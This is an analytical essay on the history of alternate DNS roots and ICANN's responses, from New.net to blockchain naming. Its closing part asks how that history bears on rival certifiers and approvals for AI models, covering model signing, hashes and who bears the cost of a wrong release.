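- **Deals with internet providers.** New.net paid some providers to install software that sent any query for one of its TLDs to New.net's own servers. The providers' customers did not have to do anything, and many presumably did not know about the arrangement.
- **A browser plug-in.** When somebody typed toys.kids, the plug-in quietly changed it to toys.kids.new.net, an ordinary name within the official .net. This worked for websites but not for most e-mail.
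- **An alternate root.** People who were willing to change their settings could point their computers at New.net's root.

New.net's plug-in still depended heavily on the system the company was trying to bypass, because each TLD that looked new to users was a label inside an existing TLD that ICANN already coordinated.

New.net claimed an audience of 16 million users at its launch. In Russo's *Re: new.net* (2001), a sceptical network engineer compared that with a rough world total of 400 million, which would make New.net's share 4%. ICANN estimated that fewer than 10% of users could use the provider arrangement. Far fewer people bought names. ICANNWiki's *New.net* reports that in 2008, after more than seven years of sales, the company claimed just over 25,000 customers worldwide.

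At its launch, New.net also said it would settle disputes over names under ICANN's policy, so its customers would still be bound by some of ICANN's rules. It was competing to supply more names and had little reason to compete over the rules for them.

ICANN responded to New.net by arguing against it. In July 2001 it accused the company of trying to build a customer base whose complaints would force ICANN to accept its TLDs, and declared that it could not let such companies "dictate or even influence" its results. Around the end of May, the Federal Trade Commission's website briefly carried a consumer warning about "unauthorized top-level domains". Mueller repeats rumours that ICANN and the Commerce Department had pressed for the warning, and that New.net and Image Online Design had lobbied to remove it, but he gives no firmer evidence for either.

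ICANN was more patient with VeriSign, the company that by then ran .com. VeriSign had started selling names in other languages without first consulting ICANN, and these names, like New.net's, needed extra software on the user's computer. ICANN accepted this as an experiment because the names respected the official root, VeriSign called the project a testbed, and the company had agreed to new contractual duties. VeriSign had also postponed a stage of the project at ICANN's request, so ICANN had some control over the project, unlike New.net's.

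New.net's own software did it more harm than ICANN's criticism. The company needed its plug-in on as many computers as possible, so it bundled the plug-in with popular file-sharing programs, often without the computer owners' knowledge. According to ICANNWiki, New.net made its profit mainly from advertising, by sending people who mistyped a web address to a page of paid links. In 2003, New.net sued to stop Lavasoft, a Swedish company whose program detected New.net's software and helped people remove it. The court dismissed the case the following year, treating Lavasoft's warnings as protected speech.

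By August 2008 New.net had removed the list of partners from its website, and the site did not change between July 2011 and its last archived copy in May 2012. The company had ruined its reputation by putting software on people's computers without asking in order to win an audience, and ICANN never had to ban it.

### Did New.net sell names that others had already sold?

In 2001, critics accused New.net of selling names under .family, .kids and .xxx that already existed in another alternate root. Russo quotes a message saying that one customer had held warren.family for four years through an alternate root called Pacific Root, and that New.net had sold the same name to someone else that Monday. The writer had asked New.net before its launch to cooperate with the existing operators, and was plainly annoyed that it had not. But anyone on the mailing list could have checked the name, and Russo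 did not dispute the claim in replying.

The evidence for .kids and .xxx is weaker. In a forum post, a writer signing as Top Level Domain Association asks Gallegos what she could do to stop New.net from taking .family, .xxx and .kids from her. The post supports the claim that both companies offered the same TLDs, but it includes no example of a name that two people had bought.

ICANN found that more than 80% of New.net's TLDs matched TLDs that Pacific Root or Name.Space was already offering or had earmarked. It conceded that there might be few actual conflicts if most holders of these names were speculators without working websites. So the reports of duplicate TLDs were right, and at least one name had two buyers, but it remains unclear how many people this harmed.

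Alternative root operators had clashed before New.net. eDNS, a coalition of alternative roots, broke up in the 1990s, and Name.Space's root was incompatible with the ORSC's. New.net seemed to coordinate with the ORSC but not with Name.Space. Each operator complained when ICANN disregarded its claims, but they had no agreed way to settle claims among themselves.

Mueller wrote that no alternate root had assigned a TLD that conflicted with an official one, but the same forum post suggests at least one exception. The poster ran TXSroot, which rejected the official .tv, Tuvalu's country code, and sold its own .tv names to television stations for $6. One post is weak evidence, and TXSroot may have had hardly any users. But it shows that someone was willing to contradict the official root despite strong commercial reasons not to.

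### The 2012 expansion

ICANN's next big round, in 2012, was far larger and far more expensive to enter.

| | 2000 round | 2012 round |
|---|---|---|
| Application instructions | 7 pages | 349 pages |
| Fee | $50,000 | $185,000 |
| TLDs per application | Several | One |
| Applications | 47 | 1,930 |

The official root had roughly 250 entries in early 2000, most of them country codes, and has since grown to about 1,450. Domain Incite counts 1,930 applications in the 2012 round, which at $185,000 each would have cost about $357 million before discounts and refunds. For the next round, ICANN planned a basic fee of $220,000 and expected about 1,500 applications.

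ICANN's expansion of TLDs did not make entry easier for Name.Space, which was running 482 TLDs in its alternate root by 2012. Other companies applied to ICANN for 189 TLDs that matched Name.Space's. Murphy (2012) reported in *Company files for injunction against 189 new gTLDs* that Name.Space would have needed almost $22 million to reapply for the 118 TLDs it had wanted in 2000. ICANN offered unsuccessful applicants from 2000 an $86,000 credit, but only on one application and only if they gave up any legal claims from the earlier round. Name.Space sued instead of applying, alleging a conspiracy between ICANN and industry insiders.

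Name.Space lost again in *Name.Space, Inc. v. Internet Corp. for Assigned Names & Numbers*. Writing for a federal appeals court in California, Judge Hurwitz (2015) held that ICANN had done what its agreement with the Commerce Department required, and that high fees and awkward rules did not prove a conspiracy. The court also found that ICANN did not compete in the markets at issue, because it neither ran TLDs nor sold names. It considered the trademark claims premature because ICANN had accepted applications for the 189 TLDs but had not yet assigned any. The court noted that Name.Space was still free to run its own TLDs in an alternate root.

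That freedom became less useful each time ICANN assigned one of the TLDs to another company. APNIC Labs explains that if the operator of an alternate root then drops its own version of the TLD, its customers' names stop working or lead to strangers' websites, and if it keeps that version, its users can no longer reach the official names under the TLD. During the lawsuit, ICANN assigned .space to a company called Radix, which then owned name.space, the name that Name.Space had taken as its own.

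### What came after

Mueller argued that alternate roots grow when ICANN adds few top-level domains and shrink when it seems ready to add more. Events since 2012 only partly support this. When APNIC Labs surveyed the field, OpenNIC, one of the older projects, survived only as "a very marginal effort". New.net no longer existed, though its decline began years before ICANN expanded the official root. But newer rivals attracted many more registrations than the older ones had, even though the official root offered more choice than ever.

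The newcomers keep their lists of names on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain together without a central operator. Namecoin began in 2011 with names ending in .bit. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) uses .eth, while Unstoppable Domains and Handshake let people register TLDs of almost any kind. APNIC Labs gives these counts, which are now some years old:

| System | Registrations | Possible clashes with the official root |
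|---|---|---|
| Namecoin | No significant use | Only if ICANN assigned .bit |
| ENS | About 406,000 "primary names" | Only if ICANN assigned .eth |
| Unstoppable Domains | About 2.6 million | Any TLD |
| Handshake | About 7 million, but only some 140,000 "unique domains" | Any TLD |

These figures count registrations rather than use, so they do not prove that people have left the official DNS in large numbers. A speculator can hold thousands of names that nobody visits, and an ordinary browser with default settings cannot find most of them. The totals do show that people have motives for building alternatives besides a shortage of TLDs, since blockchains appeal to people because no company keeps the ledger or charges a yearly fee for an entry. Without such a company, however, there may be nobody to sue and nobody to resolve the dispute when two systems sell the same name.

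Engineers have found one way for alternative names to coexist with the official DNS, which is to reserve them. Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, uses names ending in .onion, which only Tor's software can look up. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, had .onion reserved so that it would never become an ordinary TLD. Namecoin sought the same protection for .bit but didn't get it, and .eth has none either. APNIC Labs describes the effort to reserve such names as abandoned.

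Engineers from China, Japan and the United States set up the Yeti test network in 2015 to try out technical changes on separate root servers without risking the official ones. It offered no new TLDs and had no names to sell, so it posed no commercial threat to ICANN.

Russia passed a law in 2019 that created a national DNS, and from 2021 it required internet providers to use it. Mueller had foreseen in 2001 that a government could set up its own root and impose it this way. Such a system need not differ from the official root in normal times, but it lets the state change what people in the country can reach, and keep names working there if it cuts the country off from the rest of the internet. AlterNIC and New.net failed because they had to persuade users one by one, which a government with this power does not have to do.

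The table below sorts the cases by how the authorities treated them. Two do not fit any of the four labels neatly.

| Case | Known reach | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AlterNIC's extra TLDs, from 1996 | Unknown | Ignored |
| Kashpureff's diversion, 1997 | Tens of thousands of users | Prosecuted |
| Image Online Design's .web, 2000 | More than 20,000 name holders | None of the four: ICANN avoided a clash but did not admit the rival |
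| Atlantic Root Network's .biz, 2000 | 297 names, five holders | Overridden |
| ORSC | Part of the 0.3% of name servers that used alternate roots in 2000 | Ignored |
| VeriSign's multilingual names, 2001 | Unknown | Tolerated as experiment |
| New.net, 2001–2012 | Just over 25,000 customers claimed | Ignored in practice, after public criticism |
| Name.Space, from the 2012 round | 482 TLDs, few users | Overridden where TLDs matched |
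| OpenNIC | Marginal | Ignored |
| Yeti, from 2015 | Researchers and volunteers | Tolerated as experiment |
| Handshake and other blockchain systems | Millions of registrations, little evidence of use | Ignored |
| Russia's national DNS, from 2021 | The country's internet providers, by law | None of the four: a state imposed it |

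## Was root competition a healthy outlet or a threat to the network?

The main arguments about alternate roots date from 2000 and 2001. Mueller wanted ICANN to leave rivals alone, because hardly anyone would use them unless ICANN was failing. The Internet Architecture Board and ICANN feared that a second public root would leave people unable to rely on names at all. Since then, alternate roots have done little damage to the network, but there is also little sign that they made ICANN act better.

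### Why Mueller thought rivals were safe

Roots compete, in Mueller's account, as railway gauges and telephone networks once did. Each user gains when more people adopt the same standard, an effect that economists call a network externality. His argument runs as follows:

1. A name is useful only if other people can look it up, so buyers want names in the root that most people use.
2. Internet providers want their customers to reach as many names as possible, so they point their resolvers at that root too.
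3. A new root starts with few users. Its names are therefore worth little, which gives nobody a reason to join.
4. A rival can escape this trap only if the dominant root is doing something so wrong that many suppliers and customers want to leave.
5. If ICANN acts on a consensus of the internet community, as it claims, it has nothing to fear.

A rival root could probably grow even without failures by ICANN, and Mueller himself described how. He thought a company such as Microsoft or America Online could set up a viable root quickly because it could change the default settings on millions of computers. The users of those computers would have switched without forming any opinion of ICANN. New.net did something similar on a smaller scale when it paid internet providers to carry its names.

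The argument also has a problem when ICANN really is failing, because the network externalities that made rival roots safe for ICANN to tolerate also made them a weak check on it. Mueller believed ICANN was failing and blamed the rise of alternate roots on its refusal to add enough TLDs, yet few people switched to them. The National Research Council's *Signposts in Cyberspace* (2005) reports that New.net had more than 100,000 registrants across all its TLDs, while the official .biz alone had about a million. New.net's names were readily accessible from only 25% of the internet. In 2008 New.net claimed 25,000 customers, which may be a count of people rather than names, or a sign of its decline.

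### Who can reach which names

Much of the alarm about alternate roots, Mueller argued, concerned only conflicting competition, in which two roots assign the same TLD to different organisations. His three types differ in who can reach which names:

| Type | Can users of the official root reach the rival's names? | Can users of the rival root reach the official names? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition (Type 1) | Yes | Yes |
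| Additive competition (Type 2) | No | Yes |
| Conflicting competition (Type 3) | No | Not under the disputed TLD |

Under additive competition, someone who switches to the rival root loses nothing and can reach some extra names. The disadvantage falls on the person who buys one of those names, because most of the internet can't reach it. Mueller accused ICANN's defenders of treating this as conflicting competition, and called the tactic "deliberately deceptive".

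Mueller was right that additive competition differs from conflicting competition, but the first can turn into the second. New.net sold names under .hola. If ICANN later gave .hola to another company, New.net's customers would own names that led most people to strangers' websites. Mueller stressed that ICANN, not New.net, would have created the conflict. That may settle who is to blame, but New.net's customers would still lose their names. Additive competition stays harmless only while ICANN avoids every TLD that a rival has already taken.

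### The engineers' case for one root

In its comment, RFC 2826, the Internet Architecture Board starts from how people use names. Somebody who prints a web address on a poster expects every reader to reach the same website. If readers' resolvers use different roots, the website they reach depends on settings that the poster's author cannot know.

The DNS also gives software no way to handle a disagreement. A resolver accepts the first answer it finds as valid, so the user never learns that another organisation claims the same name. If two operators agreed to divide a domain between them, they would be following a single set of rules and would in effect have built a single system. The Board imagined one operator taking names with an odd number of characters and the other taking those with an even number.

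A bad root server would also be hard to get rid of. Unlike other DNS data, the root server addresses in a resolver's local file do not expire, and at many sites they were years out of date. A resolver with both good and bad addresses cannot distinguish genuine servers from fake ones, so a malicious root server might keep some users long after engineers had exposed it.

The Board did not object to private names inside an organisation's own network. But it called a single owner for each domain in the public DNS "a technical requirement, not a policy choice".

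### ICANN's appeal to the public trust

In *A Unique, Authoritative Root for the DNS* (ICP-3, 2001), ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, adopted the engineers' case and added an argument about authority. He reasoned that if one body must coordinate the root, it should act for the public and let everyone affected take part in its decisions. In his view, operators of alternate roots chose TLDs for profit or in protest and answered only to themselves, so ICANN could not give them preference when it assigned new TLDs. If it did, he warned, companies would grab every attractive TLD and then demand recognition because they had arrived first.

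ICP-3 also raised the problem of consent. Most people use a resolver that somebody else set up, and few know which root it relies on. Alternate roots could also harm people who stay with the official one. An e-mail might go to the wrong person because a computer along the way used another root. Name servers also store and pass on one another's answers, which do not show which root they came from, so an answer from an alternate root might misdirect somebody who had never heard of that root.

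ICANN did leave room for experiments. It asked that experimenters:

- label the project clearly as an experiment;
- make it understood that the project may end without giving anyone a claim to a TLD;
- coordinate with a body such as the IETF;
- adopt the common standard once the community agrees on one.

Operators could even have run a second root safely. Every DNS record carries a "class" tag, and 255 of its possible values are free for private use. A root that used one of them could share the public internet with the official root without mixing up their records. But it would need special software on users' computers, so a company that followed ICANN's advice would have started with almost no customers, and commercial operators did not use this method.

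ICANN appealed to public processes, but its board never voted on ICP-3. In ICANN's *Statement on Completion of "A Unique, Authoritative Root for the DNS" (ICP-3)* (2001), Lynn answered that he had only written down existing policy, and that his critics had not documented a different one. In August 2001, the law professors Michael Froomkin and Jonathan Weinberg asked ICANN to reconsider, arguing that Lynn had announced new policies without the consultation that ICANN's own rules required. ICANN weakened its claim to speak for the community by making a decision about its rivals this way while telling them to respect community decisions.

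### Can rivals exist, should they, and what then?

Mueller replied that the Board had confused three separate questions: whether several roots can exist, whether they should, and how to treat them once they exist.

On the first, the Board had declared more than one root in the public DNS "not technically feasible". Mueller pointed out that several were already running on the same software as the official servers, and that anyone could use them. Andrew Sullivan, who chaired the Board in 2016 but was speaking for himself, later defended the comment on a panel that Mueller moderated. He calls the single root of a hierarchy "a fact of mathematics" in the transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *Domain Name System fragmentation* (2016). Anyone who adds a second root has built a second hierarchy, and needs something above both to determine which one a name belongs to. Kaveh Panjbar, a member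 of ICANN's board, added that he would not regard such a system as part of the internet.

These positions are compatible. Two uncoordinated roots can't form one consistent set of names, and nothing stops people from running two sets. Deciding that the smaller set is not "the internet" doesn't settle how ICANN should respond when that set's users complain.

Whether rival roots should exist depends on whether their extra names are worth the incompatibility. Mueller considered that a matter of economics and policy, on which protocol engineers had no special authority. He listed five ways ICANN could treat rivals: add their TLDs to its root, ignore the rivals but avoid collisions, collide with them on purpose, seek a legal ban, or set a threshold at which it would admit a rival's TLD. RFC 2826 does not help in choosing among these options.

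He ruled out only the ban. The internet consists of private networks whose owners choose what to connect to, and a worldwide ban would need a treaty between governments. Lawmakers would also struggle to define the offence without outlawing useful new naming technology.

### Karl Auerbach's market in roots

Karl Auerbach, the ICANN director who had run networks on other roots, went further than Mueller. In *Thoughts On Internet Naming Systems* (2001), he proposed a "First Law of the Internet", under which people may use the network in any way that benefits them unless it harms the public. Anyone who wants to stop them must prove the harm with clear and convincing evidence and show that it is serious enough to justify suppression.

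He conceded that almost all the problems in the literature could happen, but asked whether they would happen often enough to need regulation. He also named some burdens on outsiders. Engineers would have one more thing to check when a connection failed, and confused customers would call their internet providers, whatever the cause.

Auerbach also denied that names had ever meant the same thing to everyone, since Amazon shows different pages to different visitors, web links go dead, and e-mail addresses pass to new owners. This answer to the engineers is weaker than it looks, because Amazon decides what its own visitors see, whereas a conflict between roots could send them to someone else.

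*Multiple Roots are "a good thing"* (Corliss, 2001), a post to a mailing list for network engineers, quotes at length Auerbach's positive vision for competing roots. Auerbach compared root operators to shops that stock TLDs. He argued that customers would want the widest choice, so every shop would end up carrying every viable TLD. No sensible shopkeeper would stock a TLD that two companies claimed, so those companies would have to settle their dispute first. The shops would then compete on extra services, such as filtering out pornography.

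Operators did not behave like this. Both New.net and ICANN assigned TLDs that others already claimed. In 2006, ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) looked for a root that carried all the official and alternative TLDs and could not find one. The committee doubted that anyone could reliably compile a list of them all, given the duplicates (*Alternative TLD Name Systems and Roots*, 2006). Auerbach had expected customers to punish operators for collisions, but most customers didn't know the collisions existed.

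### Did the predicted breakage happen?

The SSAC found little evidence that commercial rivals had attracted, or would attract, enough users to fragment the root. Auerbach noted on his blog, CaveBear, that the committee had quietly dropped ICP-3's warnings about polluted DNS caches. The committee still said that two people using different roots might get different answers, which Auerbach considered obvious.

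The documented harm is small. It involves at least one name with two buyers and the few hundred names in the alternate .biz. Kashpureff's diversion showed that false answers could spread between name servers, but he planted the false answers deliberately. The concern about consent in ICP-3 has the best support, because New.net's plug-in reached many computers without their owners' knowledge.

Business groups had feared worse problems, and in eWeek's *Sites Unseen*, a report on New.net, a director of the US Chamber of Commerce worried that customers might not reach its members' websites. That would have happened only if New.net had resolved those sites' addresses differently from the official root, and it had strong commercial reasons not to.

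This record doesn't show that competing roots would be safe if they became popular. ICANN itself had attributed the lack of harm to their rarity, and RFC 2826's warnings are about widespread use. Mueller replied that a popular rival would have a strong incentive to stay compatible with the official root. No commercial alternate root has grown large enough to test his claim.

Some of the trouble came instead from the many companies that had made up TLDs such as .corp and .home for their own networks, a practice both sides had thought harmless. These companies were not rebelling against ICANN and paid nobody for the names. Paul Vixie told the Internet Governance Forum in 2016 that the private names had made it harder for ICANN to assign the same TLDs to anyone else. The SSAC had found such conflicts ten years earlier but called them uncommon.

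Many of the problems the SSAC listed concern customers rather than the network. A commercial rival did not have to follow ICANN's dispute rules, let outsiders review its servers, or show that it could pay its running costs. If it went bankrupt, its customers could lose their domain names, but everyone else's connections would not be affected.

### Did rivals make ICANN expand?

Some of the evidence suggests that alternate roots pushed ICANN to add TLDs. In 2006 the SSAC told ICANN that it would need more TLDs because of demand for other languages and continued commercial interest. This advice came in a report about alternate roots, so the SSAC's members plainly saw the two subjects as connected. Vixie attributed the failure of every alternate root up to 2016 to ICANN's flexibility, because ICANN found a way to allow new TLDs when many people wanted them. But he was explaining why rivals failed,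 and he did not say that fear of them had moved ICANN.

The case that expansion would have come anyway is stronger. The plan for many new TLDs is older than the first organised alternate root. By Mueller's own account, the internet community was trying to coordinate that plan in late 1995, and the entrepreneurs set up their roots in 1996 after losing patience with it. The US government founded ICANN with a mandate to promote competition. According to the National Research Council, an agreement with the Commerce Department obliged ICANN in 2003 to set out how it would select new TLD operators. *New global top-level domain names*, an article in Internet Policy Review, describes demand for more TLDs as constant over the years.

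ICANN's *History of the New gTLD Program* credits the competition mandate and does not mention alternate roots. An organisation has little reason to credit its opponents, so the omission proves nothing by itself. The timing is better evidence that New.net did not push ICANN to expand. New.net launched in 2001, but ICANN's next round, in 2004, drew only ten applications. ICANN eventually approved eight, including one for .xxx, which New.net was already selling. The large expansion came in 2012, by which time New.net had stopped updating its website. If ICANN had been responding to New.net's challenge, it would probably have acted while New.net was still a threat.

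Technical risk doesn't explain the delay well either. The National Research Council's committee concluded in 2005 that ICANN could add tens of TLDs a year for several years with minimal risk to the root's stability, though some members would have preferred to add none. ICANN's long consultations about trademarks, contracts and selection rules probably explain more of the delay than caution about the servers or indifference to rivals.

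Governments seem to have been more persuasive than companies. ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) considered them the credible threat to a single root, because several countries wanted top-level domains in their own scripts and would not wait for ICANN. Some had already built their own systems. According to ICANN's *SSAC Report on Alternative TLD Name Systems and Roots* (2006), a record of the board's follow-up, staff sent the committee's report within weeks to the people working on policy for such domains. ICANN later added top-level domains in other scripts.

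The fear that a country might leave ICANN's root may also have influenced an American court. Victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran tried to seize .ir, its country code. An appeals court refused, partly to protect ICANN's interest in a stable and interoperable DNS. Farzaneh Badiei, a researcher on internet governance, told the 2016 panel that a country that lost its TLD this way might look for another root. She was interpreting the decision, since the court did not explain in detail how the transfer would cause instability.

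On this evidence, commercial alternate roots did little to check ICANN. They influenced the vote on .web and gave advocates of expansion some proof that people wanted new TLDs, but there is no good evidence that they brought the 2012 round forward by even a year.

### Did rivals fade when supply grew?

The Internet Governance Project, a research group in which Mueller is a leading figure, later argued that the controversy arose entirely because ICANN was unwilling to add TLDs, and that it faded as ICANN added more. This account fits only part of the history.

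| Period | Official root | Alternate roots |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–1997 | Plan for hundreds of TLDs stalls | AlterNIC and Name.Space open |
| 1998–2000 | ICANN's creation raises hopes | Many operators lose interest |
| 2001–2003 | Seven new TLDs, no date for more | New.net launches |
| 2004–2011 | One small round | New.net declines |
| 2012–2016 | 1,205 new TLDs | Little commercial interest |
| 2017 to April 2026 | No new applications | Blockchain roots reach millions of registrations |

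Until 2003, rivals rose and fell as Mueller predicted. New.net then declined even though official TLDs were still scarce. His prediction fit events better after 2012. Cake (2014), in *Real world Impact of multiple roots*, wrote that the new TLDs had removed almost all commercial interest in alternate roots. He expected private, experimental and political roots to survive, and gave Namecoin as an example.

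The later growth of blockchain roots seems to contradict Mueller's broader theory but fits a narrower version, in which people turn to rivals for whatever the official root does not supply. By then, anyone who wanted a name could choose from more than a thousand TLDs, but someone who wanted to own a TLD could not apply to ICANN for a new one. CircleID's *ICANN Announces Deadline for 2026 New Top-Level Domain Applications* describes the latest application window, from 30 April to 12 August 2026, as the first in over a decade. Handshake was selling TLDs during much of that gap.

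Even so, the new round may not win back Handshake's customers. ICANN's fee is far more than a hobbyist or small speculator would pay, and adding TLDs to the official root won't satisfy buyers who want names that no company controls.

Blockchain developers also face network externalities. Ryan Shea, a co-founder of the blockchain naming company Blockstack, told the Internet Governance Forum that his company would like to buy a TLD in the official root or have one reserved, so that browsers could tell which names belonged to its system. Buying one was not practical because ICANN's rules for running a TLD did not suit a system without a central operator. Name.Space and New.net had earlier sought a place in the official root while offering alternatives to it, as Blockstack did.

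### What mutual recognition would cost

Mutual recognition would remove the incompatibility, but Mueller admitted that it would also make ICANN much weaker. Companies could run top-level domains without signing ICANN's contracts, and their customers would not lose any visitors.

Mueller did not consider this objection decisive. He thought ICANN kept TLDs scarce partly because scarcity gave it power over the industry, and that trademark owners and established companies benefited. He would have preferred a "thin ICANN" that recorded applications and prevented collisions without regulating anyone. Someone who valued ICANN's protections for trademark owners would see that change as a loss, and Mueller acknowledged that whether the power is worth keeping depends on one's opinion of ICANN's policies.

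Mueller also did not want ICANN to recognise every rival root. Anyone can set up a root with no real customers, and automatic recognition would encourage people to claim TLDs by the hundred. New.net proposed that ICANN admit a TLD once it met minimal technical standards and enough unconnected people were using names in it, much as a cable company adds a popular channel. Mueller saw that this would exclude useful TLDs with few users. The official .int, for international organisations, had fewer than 100 registrants.

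ICANN never adopted a threshold of this kind. It came closest to recognising a rival's claim in 2000, when its board held back Image Online Design's .web. On 22 July 2026, Verisign (2026) announced that .web had entered the official root with Verisign as its operator. It said the parties had resolved all earlier disputes over .web on confidential terms, so the public can't tell whether Image Online Design received anything for its earlier claim.

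## How far does the DNS argument carry over to AI models?

Mueller argued that several DNS roots can operate side by side, and that a rival would stay small unless ICANN was failing badly. The argument for coexistence is even stronger for AI, because two certifiers can judge the same model without breaking anything. The reassurance that a rival would stay small mostly fails for AI. A name in an unused root is nearly useless, but a model works just as well for someone who is its only user, and a dangerous model can hurt people who never chose it.

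### Do approvals have to be unique?

The Internet Architecture Board objected to rival DNS roots because a name has to mean the same thing everywhere. Safety judgements don't have to agree, because each is the view of whoever made it. If one laboratory finds a model's safeguards adequate and another finds them weak, a buyer can read both reports and ask why they differ.

The laboratories do need to know that they tested the same model. The DNS uses a central list to prevent such confusion, but for computer files a cryptographic hash is enough. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. The same file gives the same hash on any computer, and changing even one weight gives a different hash. Two laboratories that have never dealt with each other can compare hashes to check whether they tested the same file.

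Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for publishing hashes. A developer lists every file in a model with its hash and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the list and whether a file has changed since. Developers can create their own keys, so they don't need a central body's permission to take part. IBM's *Signature verification* gives instructions for checking the company's Granite models in this way. *PAL*M* (2026) extends the idea to test results, with a verifiable record that a given score came from running a specific model on a specific test dataset.

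A hash identifies one exact file, but people often run a different one. Many people run open-weight models on their own computers as quantized copies, which are smaller because they store each weight less precisely. Someone other than the developer usually makes these copies. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None recorded enough about how its publisher made the copy for an outsider to repeat the process and compare the results.

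The problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai supplied the missing settings for four of the collections and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. But until publishers record those settings, a certificate for Larkspur's original model would not prove that a stranger's smaller copy was faithful to it. The stranger's own signature would not prove this either, because a cheat could also sign a tampered copy.

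Retraining also changes the hash. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) therefore proposes comparing patterns in the weights to tell whether one model descends from another. This could show that a "new" model is a modified version of one a certifier had rejected, but not whether the changes made it safer.

Users of a closed model never see the file. In a draft for the IETF, Sharif warns that companies can quietly substitute a weaker model for the one their customers expect. Sharif proposes signing each answer so that customers could check which model produced it.

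An official registry would have the same difficulties, since a gatekeeper's approval also applies to one version of a model. These difficulties are good reasons to write certificates carefully, but they don't require a single certifier.

### Does a rival still need a crowd?

Mueller considered network externalities the only real barrier to rival roots. The technology analyst Evans finds no comparable effect among AI models in *How will OpenAI compete?*. Around half a dozen organisations had competitive frontier models when he wrote in February 2026, and he knew of no mechanism that would give one of them a lead the others could never match. People who use an app built on a model usually don't know or care which model it is.

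Evans accepts that this could change, most obviously if models learned continuously from their users, because the most popular model might then improve fastest. *Up the Stack*, an analysis of the economics of AI, expects developers to create lock-in in other ways, such as by building their models deeply into customers' operations. A company that had organised its work around an approved model would hesitate to replace it with an unapproved one, but this kind of lock-in would not stop anyone from downloading an unapproved model for a single task.

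How much a rival needs a crowd depends on what it supplies:

| What the rival supplies | Value if hardly anyone else uses or recognises it |
|---|---|
| A name in an alternate root | Almost none |
| An advisory certificate | Little, because it has to persuade somebody |
| A rival approval | Full value to the developer, because the law makes it sufficient |
| A copy of an open-weight model | Full value to the person who runs it |

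An unknown certifier that issues advisory certificates is in much the same position as New.net was, because few people will pay attention to its judgement until others do. An unofficial host doesn't have this problem.

With AI models, a rival registry's popularity would also be weaker evidence that the gatekeeper was failing. In Mueller's view, a large following for a rival root would have shown that ICANN was failing. An unapproved AI model might become popular because the gatekeeper had wrongly refused it, but also because it was free or useful for fraud.

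### Who might insist on official approval?

Other institutions could restore some of the restraint on using unapproved models. An insurer might refuse to cover damage from an unapproved model, a cloud company might refuse to run it, and a large corporate buyer might require official approval in its contracts. A court deciding whether a company was negligent might count the use of an unapproved model against it, even if a private certifier had passed the model. These responses are all plausible, but they are predictions.

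In the comments on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Mark Datysgeld says he thinks governments can influence the supply of computing power, the main distribution platforms, public purchasing and compliance rules, and that large companies could easily benefit. But he expects this influence to mostly determine who can operate at scale through official channels. People would keep the capabilities they already have, because copies of open-weight models are stored on hard drives around the world.

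Datysgeld says small models can do a very wide range of tasks on a home graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory, and he is probably right. But he also mentions a Qwen model with 397 billion weights, which would take up almost 200 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight, more than a dozen of those cards could hold. Most people would have to rent computers to run a model of that size, so cloud companies have some control over who runs the largest open-weight models.

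These pressures would most affect banks, hospitals and other organisations with contracts and reputations to protect, and would have little effect on a criminal group with its own hardware. Network externalities discouraged everyone from using an alternate root, whatever their purpose, but insurers and corporate buyers mainly discourage people who were likely to follow the rules anyway.

### Who bears the cost of a mistake?

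People who switched to an alternate root mostly risked their own convenience. ICANN worried that the effects would spread to others, but there was little documented harm. If an AI model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the victims include patients who had no say in who approved the model.

Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a member of ICANN's board from 2013 to 2015, makes a similar distinction in CircleID's *Internet, Artificial Intelligence and the UN*. He argues that AI needs rules much more than the internet did, because engineers could be left to run the internet day to day without high risks. He adds that there was always an institution behind the internet's servers and registries, whereas AI systems can act with far more autonomy.

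Mueller would dispute part of this. In *The Myth of AGI*, he traces fears of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most things humans can, to three related fallacies. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) also rejects "AI" as a useful name for what governments want to regulate, because he sees what people call AI as a global system of devices, networks, data and software.

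But the argument about bystanders doesn't depend on AGI. Models had already broken into real systems by the autumn of 2026, and an attack that crippled a hospital would be serious even if it didn't threaten humanity. Karl Auerbach, who was more permissive than Mueller about rival roots, still accepted restrictions on anything that somebody could prove was seriously harmful to the public. His rule could justify blocking a dangerous model, but only if the gatekeeper proved the harm. Officials withdrew Fable on what one critic called verbal evidence, which would not meet that standard.

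Wrong refusals hurt bystanders too. If the gatekeeper holds back a model that is good at finding security holes, a hospital may keep using software that the model could have helped to repair. However, a wrong refusal is easier to correct than a wrong release. Officials restored Fable within five weeks, but nobody can recall a model's weights once other people have copied them.

### Mueller's three types, with models instead of names

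**Mutual recognition.** If the federal testing centre and an IVO designated by California agreed to accept each other's approvals, Larkspur would need only one approval and could go to whichever body had time. Between DNS roots, such an agreement would also fix their incompatibility, but approvals don't have that problem, so the main gain here is speed. However, a developer who disliked the federal centre's conditions could get approval from the other body instead. Mueller acknowledged the same drawback for ICANN.

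**Additive competition.** A private certifier could take a model whose hacking skills fall below the threshold for the American review, test whether it would help someone make a biological weapon, and publish the result. This would fill a gap without contradicting anyone. But if the certifier cleared a model that the gatekeeper was still testing and later refused, the two would conflict. ICANN could avoid a clash over .hola by assigning a different TLD, but a gatekeeper that finds a model dangerous can't avoid the clash by refusing a different one.

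**Conflicting competition.** Suppose a private certifier had cleared Fable in the week officials withdrew it, and the law had allowed Anthropic to restore access based on that approval. The official refusal would have had no effect. When two DNS roots conflict, each root's decision applies only to its own users, and some of them will notice that links go to the wrong place. With AI models, one approval overrides any number of refusals, and users see no errors that would reveal the conflict.

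A conflict in the opposite direction, where the gatekeeper approves a model and a certifier publishes a warning about it, is much less worrying, because the gatekeeper keeps all its powers and the public learns something. Mueller's types don't distinguish between these two situations. He didn't need to, because neither of two conflicting DNS roots is more cautious than the other.

### Must approvers cooperate?

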